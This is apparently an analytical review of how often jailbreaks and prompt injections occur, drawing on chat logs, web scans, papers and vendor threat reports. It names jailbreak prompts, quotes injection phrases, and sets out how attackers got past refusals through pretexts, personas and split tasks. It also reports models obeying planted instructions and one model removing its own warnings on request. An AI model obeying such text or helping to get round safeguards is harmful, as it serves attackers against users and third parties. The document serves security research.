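| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9% |
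| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2% |

DAN had the most users, but a smaller group used Narotica far more often. Several of the prompts' names suggest that people wanted sexual content. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects sexual, violent, hateful and similar content, classified 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual.

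Zhao and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the model's reply as toxic. This works reasonably well for sexual content, but the classifiers might not have flagged a reply that calmly explained how to commit a crime. This may partly explain DAN's low success rate.

In the abstract of an early version of the paper, *(InThe)WildChat*, the researchers claimed that people using jailbreak prompts from online platforms produced most of the potentially unsafe use, and that these prompts succeeded more than 70% of the time. Neither claim is in the final abstract, and the early version's own figures don't support them. Its collection had about 1.65 million turns (a turn is one message and its reply), and 10.8% of the user messages, or about 178,000, were toxic. The seven prompts were used only 9,845 times. Each use would have had to lead to about nine toxic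 messages to produce most of the total, but the average conversation had two and a half turns. Less prominent prompts could make up some of the difference, but Zhao and colleagues didn't count them. Of the seven prompts, only JailMommy succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the average success rate over all 9,845 uses was about 52%.

The collection grew by more than half between the two versions, but the counts for the seven prompts stayed the same, so they probably cover only the early data. If so, the seven prompts appeared in at most 1.5% of conversations, and at most 0.7% of users tried any of them. These figures exclude jailbreaks that people wrote themselves or copied from less popular sources.

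### Two ways to count jailbreaks in the same chats

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, held between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models and compare them. In 54,427 of these conversations (5.4%), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message.

Zheng and colleagues called a conversation a jailbreak "attempt" if the tool flagged anything the user wrote, and a "success" if it flagged anything the model wrote. By this definition, a plain request for an erotic story is a jailbreak attempt, even if the model would not refuse it. Attempts ranged from 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 to 22.8% with Vicuna-33B, an open-source model. Vicuna-33B produced flagged text in 6,721 conversations, 6,279 of which involved sexual content. Many users had probably just found a model that would write what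 they wanted.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the English conversations in this collection for the wording of jailbreak prompts, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They found it in 6,403 of about 1.5 million user messages, or 0.43%. A language model checked a sample of these and classified 82% as real jailbreak attempts, which lowers the estimate to 0.35% of messages. Even if each of the 6,403 messages came from a different conversation, only 0.8% of conversations would contain one.

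The two methods find mostly different messages. A typical jailbreak prompt tells the model to drop its rules without using any toxic language, so the moderation tool misses it. Most toxic messages contain no jailbreak wording. Searching for wording also can't find a trick that nobody has put on the list. It would probably miss a prompt from a novice who claimed to need fake news for their own protection, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

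The 6,403 messages contained only 2,199 different texts, and one DAN prompt appeared 191 times. This repetition is further evidence that far more people use jailbreak prompts than write them, though some of it comes from the same people trying a prompt on several models.

Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to chatbots in general, because people came to this website to test and compare models. They also found that users behaved differently with different models, even before the model had replied. The moderation tool flagged between 0.2% and 7.0% of opening messages for harassment or hate, depending on the model. After the model had replied, the range was narrower, from 0.3% to 2.3%. The differences therefore seem to come mostly from who chose each model and what they wanted to test. Jailbreak attempts may vary between chatbots for the same reason.

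### Is there a ceiling on complexity?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six collections totaling 2.2 million conversations. About 90% come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so this is largely a new analysis of the same chats. The rest include conversations from two public hacking events at the security conference DEF CON. A classifier rated something the user wrote as toxic in 110,229 conversations (5.0%). Creo and colleagues counted all of these as jailbreaks, and counted the 36,288 in which the model's reply was also toxic as successful.

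Creo and colleagues compared the jailbreaks with the other conversations on measures including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far the text could be compressed. Nearly all the differences were negligible. They conclude that limited human ingenuity restricts how complex jailbreaks become, and that attackers and defenders are not in an endless arms race.

The study's definition of a jailbreak undermines this conclusion, because it counts a user who swears at the model as a jailbreaker but not one who politely asks it to play a retired librarian and reveal a forbidden ending. The study therefore compares toxic conversations with non-toxic ones, and there is no obvious reason why toxic messages should be complex.

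A large difference between real jailbreak prompts and ordinary messages could easily disappear in this comparison. Creo and colleagues used a measure called Cliff's delta. If *X* is the length of a randomly chosen jailbreak and *Y* the length of a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

They treated any δ between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Suppose one in ten of their "jailbreaks" contains a real jailbreak prompt and is longer than every ordinary conversation, while the other nine are just like ordinary conversations. The nine contribute nothing to δ on average, so δ is 0.1, which counts as negligible.

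Some evidence supports such a difference. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, while the average user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M had about 70. Creo and colleagues used length as one of their measures, though it isn't the same as sophistication. It showed the largest of the few differences they found (δ = 0.20 for successful jailbreaks).

Their second argument for a ceiling is that none of their measures follows a power law, a type of distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. This doesn't imply an upper limit, because the alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no maximum either, although extreme values are rarer in them. Measures of text also miss some kinds of ingenuity. For example, a Crescendo attack, which builds up to a forbidden request over several messages, can consist entirely of short, simple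 sentences.

They also found, more convincingly, that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time, while the toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Zhao and colleagues had noticed the same drop and attributed it to an OpenAI update on 27 June. Users apparently kept asking for the same sorts of things but got them less often.

### Conversations that people chose to publish

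Knostic, a company that sells AI security products, reports a much lower rate. It analyzed 13,455 conversations that users had made public through tools such as ShareGPT, and found no policy violation in 99.06% of them and only one successful jailbreak (Aharon, *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*). About 80% of the conversations were educational.

Aharon, a psychologist, says the main explanation for the result is that people are unlikely to publish a conversation that makes them look bad. She acknowledges that private conversations might be different.

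Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that the difference could be large. When they ran OpenAI's moderation tool on several collections, it flagged 0.16% of user messages from ShareGPT and 6.05% from WildChat, about 38 times the rate. Knostic's 99% therefore reflects what people are willing to show others, and is weak evidence of how often they try jailbreaks in private.

### Why the rates differ

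The published rates range from about a quarter to less than one in ten thousand:

| Source | What the share is of | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly chatbot users in the UK | Ever having tried to get past a refusal | 25.5% to 27.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompts shared in 14 sources | A jailbreak prompt, mostly according to users' tags | 9.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M | A flagged message from the user or the model | 5.4% |
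| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in six collections | A toxic message from the user | 5.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Conversations in early WildChat data | One of seven well-known jailbreak prompts | At most 1.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Typical jailbreak wording | 0.35% to 0.43% |
| Aharon | Conversations that users made public | A successful jailbreak | 0.007% |

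Much of the gap between the survey and the logs arises because the survey measures the share of people who tried a jailbreak, while the logs show the share of conversations or messages that contain one. Suppose 1,000 people each have 250 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 255 of them try a jailbreak in two of those conversations. A survey would find that 25.5% of users had tried one, while a search of the logs would find jailbreaks in 510 of 250,000 conversations, or 0.2%.

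A few heavy users can also raise the rate of jailbreak prompts per conversation without much changing the share of people who use them. In WildChat, the 211 users of Narotica account for 40% of all uses of the seven prompts. If each of them had used Narotica only once, the total for the seven prompts would be more than a third lower.

Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. The survey counts polite rephrasing, which a search for toxic language or jailbreak wording would miss. The toxicity studies count plain requests that involve no trick, so their rates would probably be lower without them. But they also miss jailbreak prompts written in non-toxic language, so 5% isn't a reliable upper limit.

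### How typical are the public logs?

People who use a free research website may differ from ordinary ChatGPT users. They might be more interested in testing models, and someone who wants to try a jailbreak has a good reason to choose a site that doesn't require an account, because they don't risk having one banned. But users of WildChat's site knew that researchers might publish their conversations, which could have discouraged people with something to hide.

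OpenAI has published one comparison of WildChat with its own private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Another model checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, including disallowed content and false claims about completed work. The researchers then compared the rate of each kind with their estimate of its rate in real ChatGPT traffic.

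The rates predicted from WildChat were typically within a factor of three or four of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is fairly close, given that the conversations were two to three years old and that some kinds of bad behaviour were thousands of times as common as others. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour that mainly matters when a model works as an agent, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

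The comparison measured how often models behave badly, and Sheahan and Carroll did not report how often users try jailbreaks in either set of conversations. Some disallowed replies follow a jailbreak attempt, so the result is weak evidence that WildChat's users don't ask for wildly different things from ChatGPT's. But a prediction that was off by a factor of three would count as good in this test, so WildChat could contain three times as many jailbreak attempts as ordinary ChatGPT traffic, or a third as many, and the test might not detect it.

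## How common are prompt injections on the web?

Vendors keep most records of jailbreak attempts private, but anyone can search public web pages for planted instructions. A search of 1.2 billion pages found such instructions on about eight pages per million. Hardly any were meant to steal data, and many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their pages.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

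Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24,834,442 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers searched for phrases because running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected known wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions", to produce 3,963 phrases. These matched 27,860 passages, many of them in tutorials, news articles and sample code about prompt injection. Two reviewers judged similar passages together and kept those that gave a model an instruction and didn't merely quote or describe one. They confirmed 12,075 injections (43% of the matches) on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

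The reviewers made an exception for HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page. They accepted every match there because a matching phrase is very unlikely to appear in a header by accident. That is reasonable, but headers held at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections, so a large share of the total got the lightest check.

The rates are

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000}\times 10^6 \approx 8.1 \text{ pages per million} \qquad \frac{285}{24{,}834{,}442}\times 10^6 \approx 11.5 \text{ hosts per million}$$

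or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

These two rates measure different things, although they look similar. A site's operator can add an instruction to a server setting that sends it out with every page. That single decision adds one to the host count but may add hundreds to the page count. On a jobs site, each advert may have a different author, so dozens of separate decisions would add only one to the host count.

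| Who controls that part of the page | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 | 42 |
| Contributors, for example of job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 | 82 |
| Users writing comments or forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 | 1.6 |

A few hosts can therefore change the page rate a lot. Two hosts account for 1,463 pages with instructions for a model to write a story. Without these two hosts, the page rate could have been as much as 15% lower, but the host rate would hardly have changed.

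Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no web page links to. They confirmed another 3,312 injections there, on 2,046 pages and 1,757 hosts. They found these by searching for the same kinds of phrase, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by the number of hosts in Common Crawl gives 82 per million, which is seven times too high.

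### What the instructions are for

The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections from the three sources by purpose, giving some of them more than one label.

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
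| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive prompt injections are requests for nonsense, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157 contain commands that could do damage, such as deleting a database. Most of the injections meant to detect bots instruct an AI to include a giveaway word in its answer, which lets an employer spot AI-written job applications.

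Attempts to manipulate reputations include 1,040 injections that promote a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review. Another 48 promote a job candidate, as the hidden line in David C's example CV does. These 48 appear on just 40 pages, though most CVs go straight to employers rather than onto the public web. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system prompt and four target secrets such as access keys.

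The word "disrupting" describes the instructions in the text, and the writer's motive may be different. In one notice, the writer tells models to return random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The writer was presumably trying to protect the site.

### Hidden, copied and old

About 88% of the injections are invisible to an ordinary visitor. Most of these are in places that a browser never displays, including headers, comments in the page's code and descriptions meant for search engines. Another 2,703 are in the page's text but hidden, often by making the letters the same colour as the background. Only 236 were plainly visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. The rest had disappeared by then or were on pages that wouldn't load.

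Just over half of the injections in the full collection are in headers, mostly in fields with names like "X-AI". Every header is invisible to visitors, so hiding an instruction isn't good evidence of bad intent. An injection in a header can affect an application only if the application passes headers to its model, and an application that needs only the text of a page has no reason to.

Much of the injected text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of those cover 95% of cases. The most common one, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. A filter that recognised the 54 templates would catch most of the injections they collected, at least until people changed the wording.

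The researchers also report that 99% of the injections directly order the model to drop its task. This figure is less informative than it seems, because many of the phrases they searched for were such orders.

Many injections had been in place for a long time. Among pages that had an injection in October 2025 and older copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained one three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures leave out injections that disappeared before October 2025. By January 2026, however, about a third of the injections in the body of a page (1,583 of 4,608) had gone, some because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

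### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random, with one page for each. They had 13 models summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
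| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors arose because the longer formats didn't fit into some models' context windows. Failed trials don't count as resistance, but leaving them out would raise the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so the low figures must have other causes too. The researchers think a page's code helps a model detect hidden passages.

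Plain text may also have had the opposite effect. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so the model may never have received the instruction in some of those trials.

The three smallest models followed injected instructions most often, 8.0% of the time on plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in only 5 of their 800 trials and pointed out the injection in 201. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

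If an assistant summarised a million random pages from the archive as plain text, about eight would contain one of these injections. At a success rate of 3.9%, the assistant would obey 0.3 injections on average. This estimate is rough, because the test gave rare and common injections equal weight and people don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, but higher rates on some kinds of site where people might well use an assistant, such as job listings and shops. They tested only summaries, so the figures don't show how often an agent with email or payment tools would do something harmful.

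### Google's scan

Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It first searched for phrases common in injections, then used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text as belonging to the page or out of place, and finally had people review what was left. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, largely because researchers and teachers quote injections when they write about them.

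Many of the real injections were pranks, including an instruction for AI systems to tweet like a bird. Others were meant to promote the site's business, keep AI agents away, or give what Google considered helpful guidance on summarising the page. One site tried to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts at data theft and a few commands to delete a user's files. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and it thought most of the people writing the injections were experimenting or joking.

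These findings broadly agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring, but both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases and so would miss the same kinds of injections.

Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute numbers. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, unlike one from 2,500 to 3,300. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If it compared raw counts, a snapshot of 2.64 billion pages would contain 32% more cases than one of 2 billion even if the web hadn't changed. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and it doesn't show how common malicious injections are.

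### Cases from security companies

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes twelve cases that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found on live websites. The team had also reported a more elaborate case in December 2025, a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injections telling an AI reviewer to approve the advert, and whoever made it had numbered the methods of hiding them in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a real advert checker.

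Other cases included instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation and send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of cases were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation, but it doesn't report the total number of cases or how many pages it examined. It also classes 37.8% of its injections as visible text, compared with 1.5% in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The gap is so wide that neither figure can be assumed to hold for the web as a whole.

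*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four trigger phrases. It doesn't show that any of the injections worked. Unit 42 also lists one of the ten, a $5,000 PayPal instruction on the same website, so adding the two collections would count at least one case twice.

Sewani calls that instruction "weaponized" because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps. These details suggest that the author wanted an agent to carry it out, or wanted it to look that way, but someone could have written the same text as a joke. Sewani also infers that the attackers use organised tools, because some sites share wording. Copying is a simpler explanation, and Khodayari and colleagues say their own data show no coordination. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns,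 according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Both security companies sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the alarming cases. Their examples still show that people have put instructions to steal money and destroy data on public websites, but not how many people have done so.

### Posts on a network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents write the posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,615,098 posts over 78 days and checked them against 11 text patterns. It flagged 9,247 posts (0.35%) as prompt injection. These came from 1,746 (1.0%) of the 175,886 agents that had posted.

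That is more than 400 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. A higher rate is plausible, since every reader on Moltbook is supposed to be an AI, so an injection there has a large audience. But the patterns used to flag Moltbook posts include fragments of ordinary programming commands, which an agent might post while giving another agent honest technical advice. Gautam and colleagues describe these labels as approximate and don't report checking the flagged posts by hand, a step that removed more than half of the matches in Common Crawl.

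A broader definition gives a far higher figure. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found "action-inducing" language in 7,173 of 39,026 posts, or 18.4%. They counted any post with wording that tells the reader to do something, which could include a recipe. Most instructions that agents give each other aren't attacks.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post manuscripts. The instructions were for any AI system that a reviewer might use to assess the paper. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched the site for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 papers with hidden instructions, one more than the newspaper had found. Some contained a simple request for praise,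 and others contained a detailed framework for the whole assessment.

Lin's count of eighteen is a minimum and doesn't give a rate. A search for known phrases misses new ones, and Lin points out that authors could hide an instruction in a paper during review and remove it before publication. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey from September 2026, still relies on this count, so the best available number is more than a year old.

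One defence of the hidden text was that it was a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly. Lin rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used AI, for example by making the AI use an unusual word, so it doesn't need to ask for praise.

The instructions may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple test of a hidden instruction from a real paper. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to. Its review was positive, but so was the one it had written without the hidden text. In other controlled studies, hidden instructions raised AI reviewers' ratings, though the effect varied widely between models.

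Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it instructions. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) finds that rephrasing an abstract can improve an AI's assessment of the same science. A search for injections would not detect this rephrasing, which arguably isn't an injection, since authors have long polished abstracts to impress reviewers.

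### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a form of injection it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction to its memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

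Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding the buttons advertised it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft doesn't report how many links it examined, how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the message. The effect varied between assistants, and some previously reported attacks no longer worked.

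The company writes the instruction, but the assistant receives it as the user's own message, so role tags that mark web text as untrusted would not help.

### What a phrase search misses

None of the button prompts that Microsoft published contains a command to ignore the assistant's earlier instructions. A request to summarise a page and remember its author looks like something a user might type, so a search for typical attack phrases would probably miss it.

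Other injections escape detection because they are disguised. The advert for military glasses used invisible characters, letters from other alphabets, encoded text, several languages and a script that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search would miss many such disguises, as well as instructions inside images. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. Neither Khodayari and colleagues' search nor Google's covered most social media, private email or anything else behind a login. An attacker who wants to fool one company's assistant can send it a single email without publishing anything.

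Both web scans therefore probably make injections seem cruder as well as rarer than they are, because the easiest phrases to search for are the well-known ones.

Nobody knows how many injections the searches miss. If Khodayari and colleagues found one in ten of the injections on the pages they searched, and the rest were spread over pages in the same way, the true rate would be about 81 pages per million. If they found one in a hundred, it would be about 806 per million, or less than one page in a thousand. Injections would then be rare on ordinary public pages even if the search missed 99% of them. The same may not be true of inboxes and other private places, for which nobody has published a comparable search.

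### Is "do not train on this" an attack?

People who study these notices disagree about what to call them. Khodayari and colleagues class them as defensive. Unit 42 counts "benign anti-scraping" as a low-severity attack. Sewani describes one site's hidden notice as a denial-of-service attack. The notice tells AI systems that the copyright owner has forbidden them to answer questions about the page, and that they should write a poem about corn instead.

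A plain copyright notice isn't an adversarial prompt, because it doesn't try to override the wishes of whoever runs the model. It tells a crawler's operators what the owner allows and leaves the decision to them. Text that addresses an AI directly isn't necessarily adversarial either. For example, Unit 42's article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples it contains, which is what their users would want.

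Some website owners go further and, before stating their terms, order the model to ignore its previous instructions. This is an adversarial prompt, even if the owner has good reasons, because it tries to take the decision away from the person using the model. A line in a job advert that tricks an applicant's AI into revealing itself is also an adversarial prompt, even though many people would side with the employer.

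Such orders are also poorly targeted. A company collecting training data can copy a page without any model reading it, so the order does not stop the company. The models that do read the page may be working for ordinary visitors, such as a blind person who has asked an assistant to read it aloud. If the assistant obeys the order and returns random numbers, the visitor cannot hear what the page says.

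Website owners have few better options. They can use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers may fetch, but compliance is voluntary and AI agents don't consistently respect it. Khodayari and colleagues see a need for machine-readable rules that owners can enforce.

The count depends heavily on how these notices are classified. Promotion, data theft and destructive commands appear on at most 1,408 of the 11,722 pages in the full collection, or 12%. If the share in Common Crawl is the same, that is about one page per million. This excludes the many requests for nonsense, which could come from vandals, jokers or site owners trying to drive scrapers away.

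## How do criminals, state groups and competitors use adversarial prompts?

Criminals and state hackers ask language models for much the same help as other people, such as fixing code or translating a message. They often get it without using any trick, because nothing in the request reveals the crime. When a model refuses, they may invent a respectable reason for asking, break the job into smaller pieces or try another model. Nearly all the public evidence comes from vendors, who can examine what these people typed.

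### How vendors find the cases

An investigation may begin with a classifier's alert or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes examples of both. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, and investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. In another, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. In both cases, Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the operation.

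Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. They show what some people have done with its Claude models, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That total can't provide a rate either, because it depends on how many cases OpenAI found and chose to publish. Threat reports also leave out people the vendor didn't notice, some of whom may have written the most successful adversarial prompts.

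Vendors can't directly see what happens to an operation's output after it leaves their systems. Anthropic can see someone write fake news with Claude, but it has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn whether anyone read it. Bans also don't always last. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the bans in May 2026, and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

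### Students, researchers and auditors

Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, writes that until January 2025 attackers used Google's Gemini models mostly to save time. By November 2025, they were also inventing reasons for their requests. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The pretext is clever because a real student might ask for the same help.

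Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes another case. APT31, a hacking group based in China, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a new tool, then asked for an analysis of the results of tests against specific American targets. Google reports that this and similar activity triggered Gemini's safety responses and that it disabled the group's accounts. Google does not say how much help the group had already received.

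The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a second group, UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a security expert examining routers for flaws. Google classes this as a jailbreak by persona. Unlike DAN, a character free of rules, a security expert has a legitimate reason to look for flaws, so the persona makes the request seem proper.

Google doesn't compare these prompts with the same requests made without a pretext, so it's unclear how much the pretexts helped. Ordinary users also tell models to act as experts in the hope of better answers, and the attackers may have wanted that too. Other attackers tried to improve the model's answers by giving it a collection of over 85,000 past software vulnerabilities to learn from, which may have had nothing to do with refusals.

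UNC795, another group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused when the group tried to create tools that broke Google's policy, but the group's regular use suggests that it found the other answers useful.

### Requests that look harmless

In its May report, Google says attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. For example, APT41, a group based in China, gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked it to explain them. A North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters looked up technical job roles and salaries. An Iranian group, APT42, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond, which is similar to what a salesperson might ask for.

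Some malware sends its own prompts to language models. HONESTCUE, a program that Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write short code that downloads a file and runs it. Many legitimate installers also download and run files, and Google acknowledges that the prompt isn't malicious in itself. The harm comes from running the code on a victim's computer, which Gemini cannot detect.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and asks where to tap. This request is ordinary for an assistant that operates a phone, but the prompt also gives Gemini a harmless persona, which Google believes is meant to get past the safety filters.

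Scammers use models for ordinary writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes networks that had ChatGPT write messages to potential victims, apparently to make them more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models for different steps. One vendor may therefore see only a translation request, while another sees the request for a list of targets.

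By late 2026, attackers were also using software to direct models through long tasks. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports a case from Google's September research in which a group of AI agents took under six hours to plan, build and run a large campaign to steal login details. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, agents can compare a program before and after a security update, identify the flaw it fixed, and write and test an attack on computers that haven't installed the update. Legitimate security researchers make such comparisons too, so attackers may not need a pretext to get a model's help with this part of the work.

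### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It found that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had used AI to prepare for an attack, for instance by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one part of a network to another after breaking in.

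These percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and knew enough about to assess, so they can't show what share of Claude's users write malware. They are also based on the type of attack, not the prompt, and don't show how many of the 832 needed a jailbreak.

Anthropic also scored how dangerous each attacker was. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but a change in which accounts Anthropic investigated could also explain the rise. For example, if it examined 100 higher-risk accounts in each period but the number of low-risk accounts it examined fell from 200 to 79, the higher-risk share would rise from 33% to 56%.

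Some evidence points to a real shift. Use of AI for phishing, which helps attackers get into a system, fell by 8.6%, while use of AI to find valid accounts inside a system rose by 8.9%. Anthropic also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It concludes that AI now performs technical work that less skilled attackers once couldn't do. But these figures come from the same selection of accounts as the risk scores, so they could have changed for the same reason.

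### What people did when Claude refused

Anthropic's September report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Claude or its filters blocked the most obviously harmful requests and the user found another way to continue:

| Operation | What the safeguards stopped | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
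| A commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections | Several requests, including work on a fabricated dossier about a politician | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| Chinese police surveillance | A weekly report on potential unrest | Prompted again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to "control" |
| Iranian malware and phishing | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks |
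| Iranian domestic surveillance | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Asked for surveillance software, which Claude often helped to write |
| Missile development in Yemen | Many requests, though not all | Hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions |

None of these users needed a string of gibberish or had to ask the model to play a character without rules. Rewording a request to get past a refusal or lying about its purpose still counts as a jailbreak, but splitting a task into harmless requests does not. The Iranian malware developer's fake login page, for instance, might have looked like ordinary web design until somebody connected it to the code that sent off the passwords. Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when this user divided the work between smaller sessions.

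The safeguards sometimes failed with little effort from the user. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In a Russian media operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

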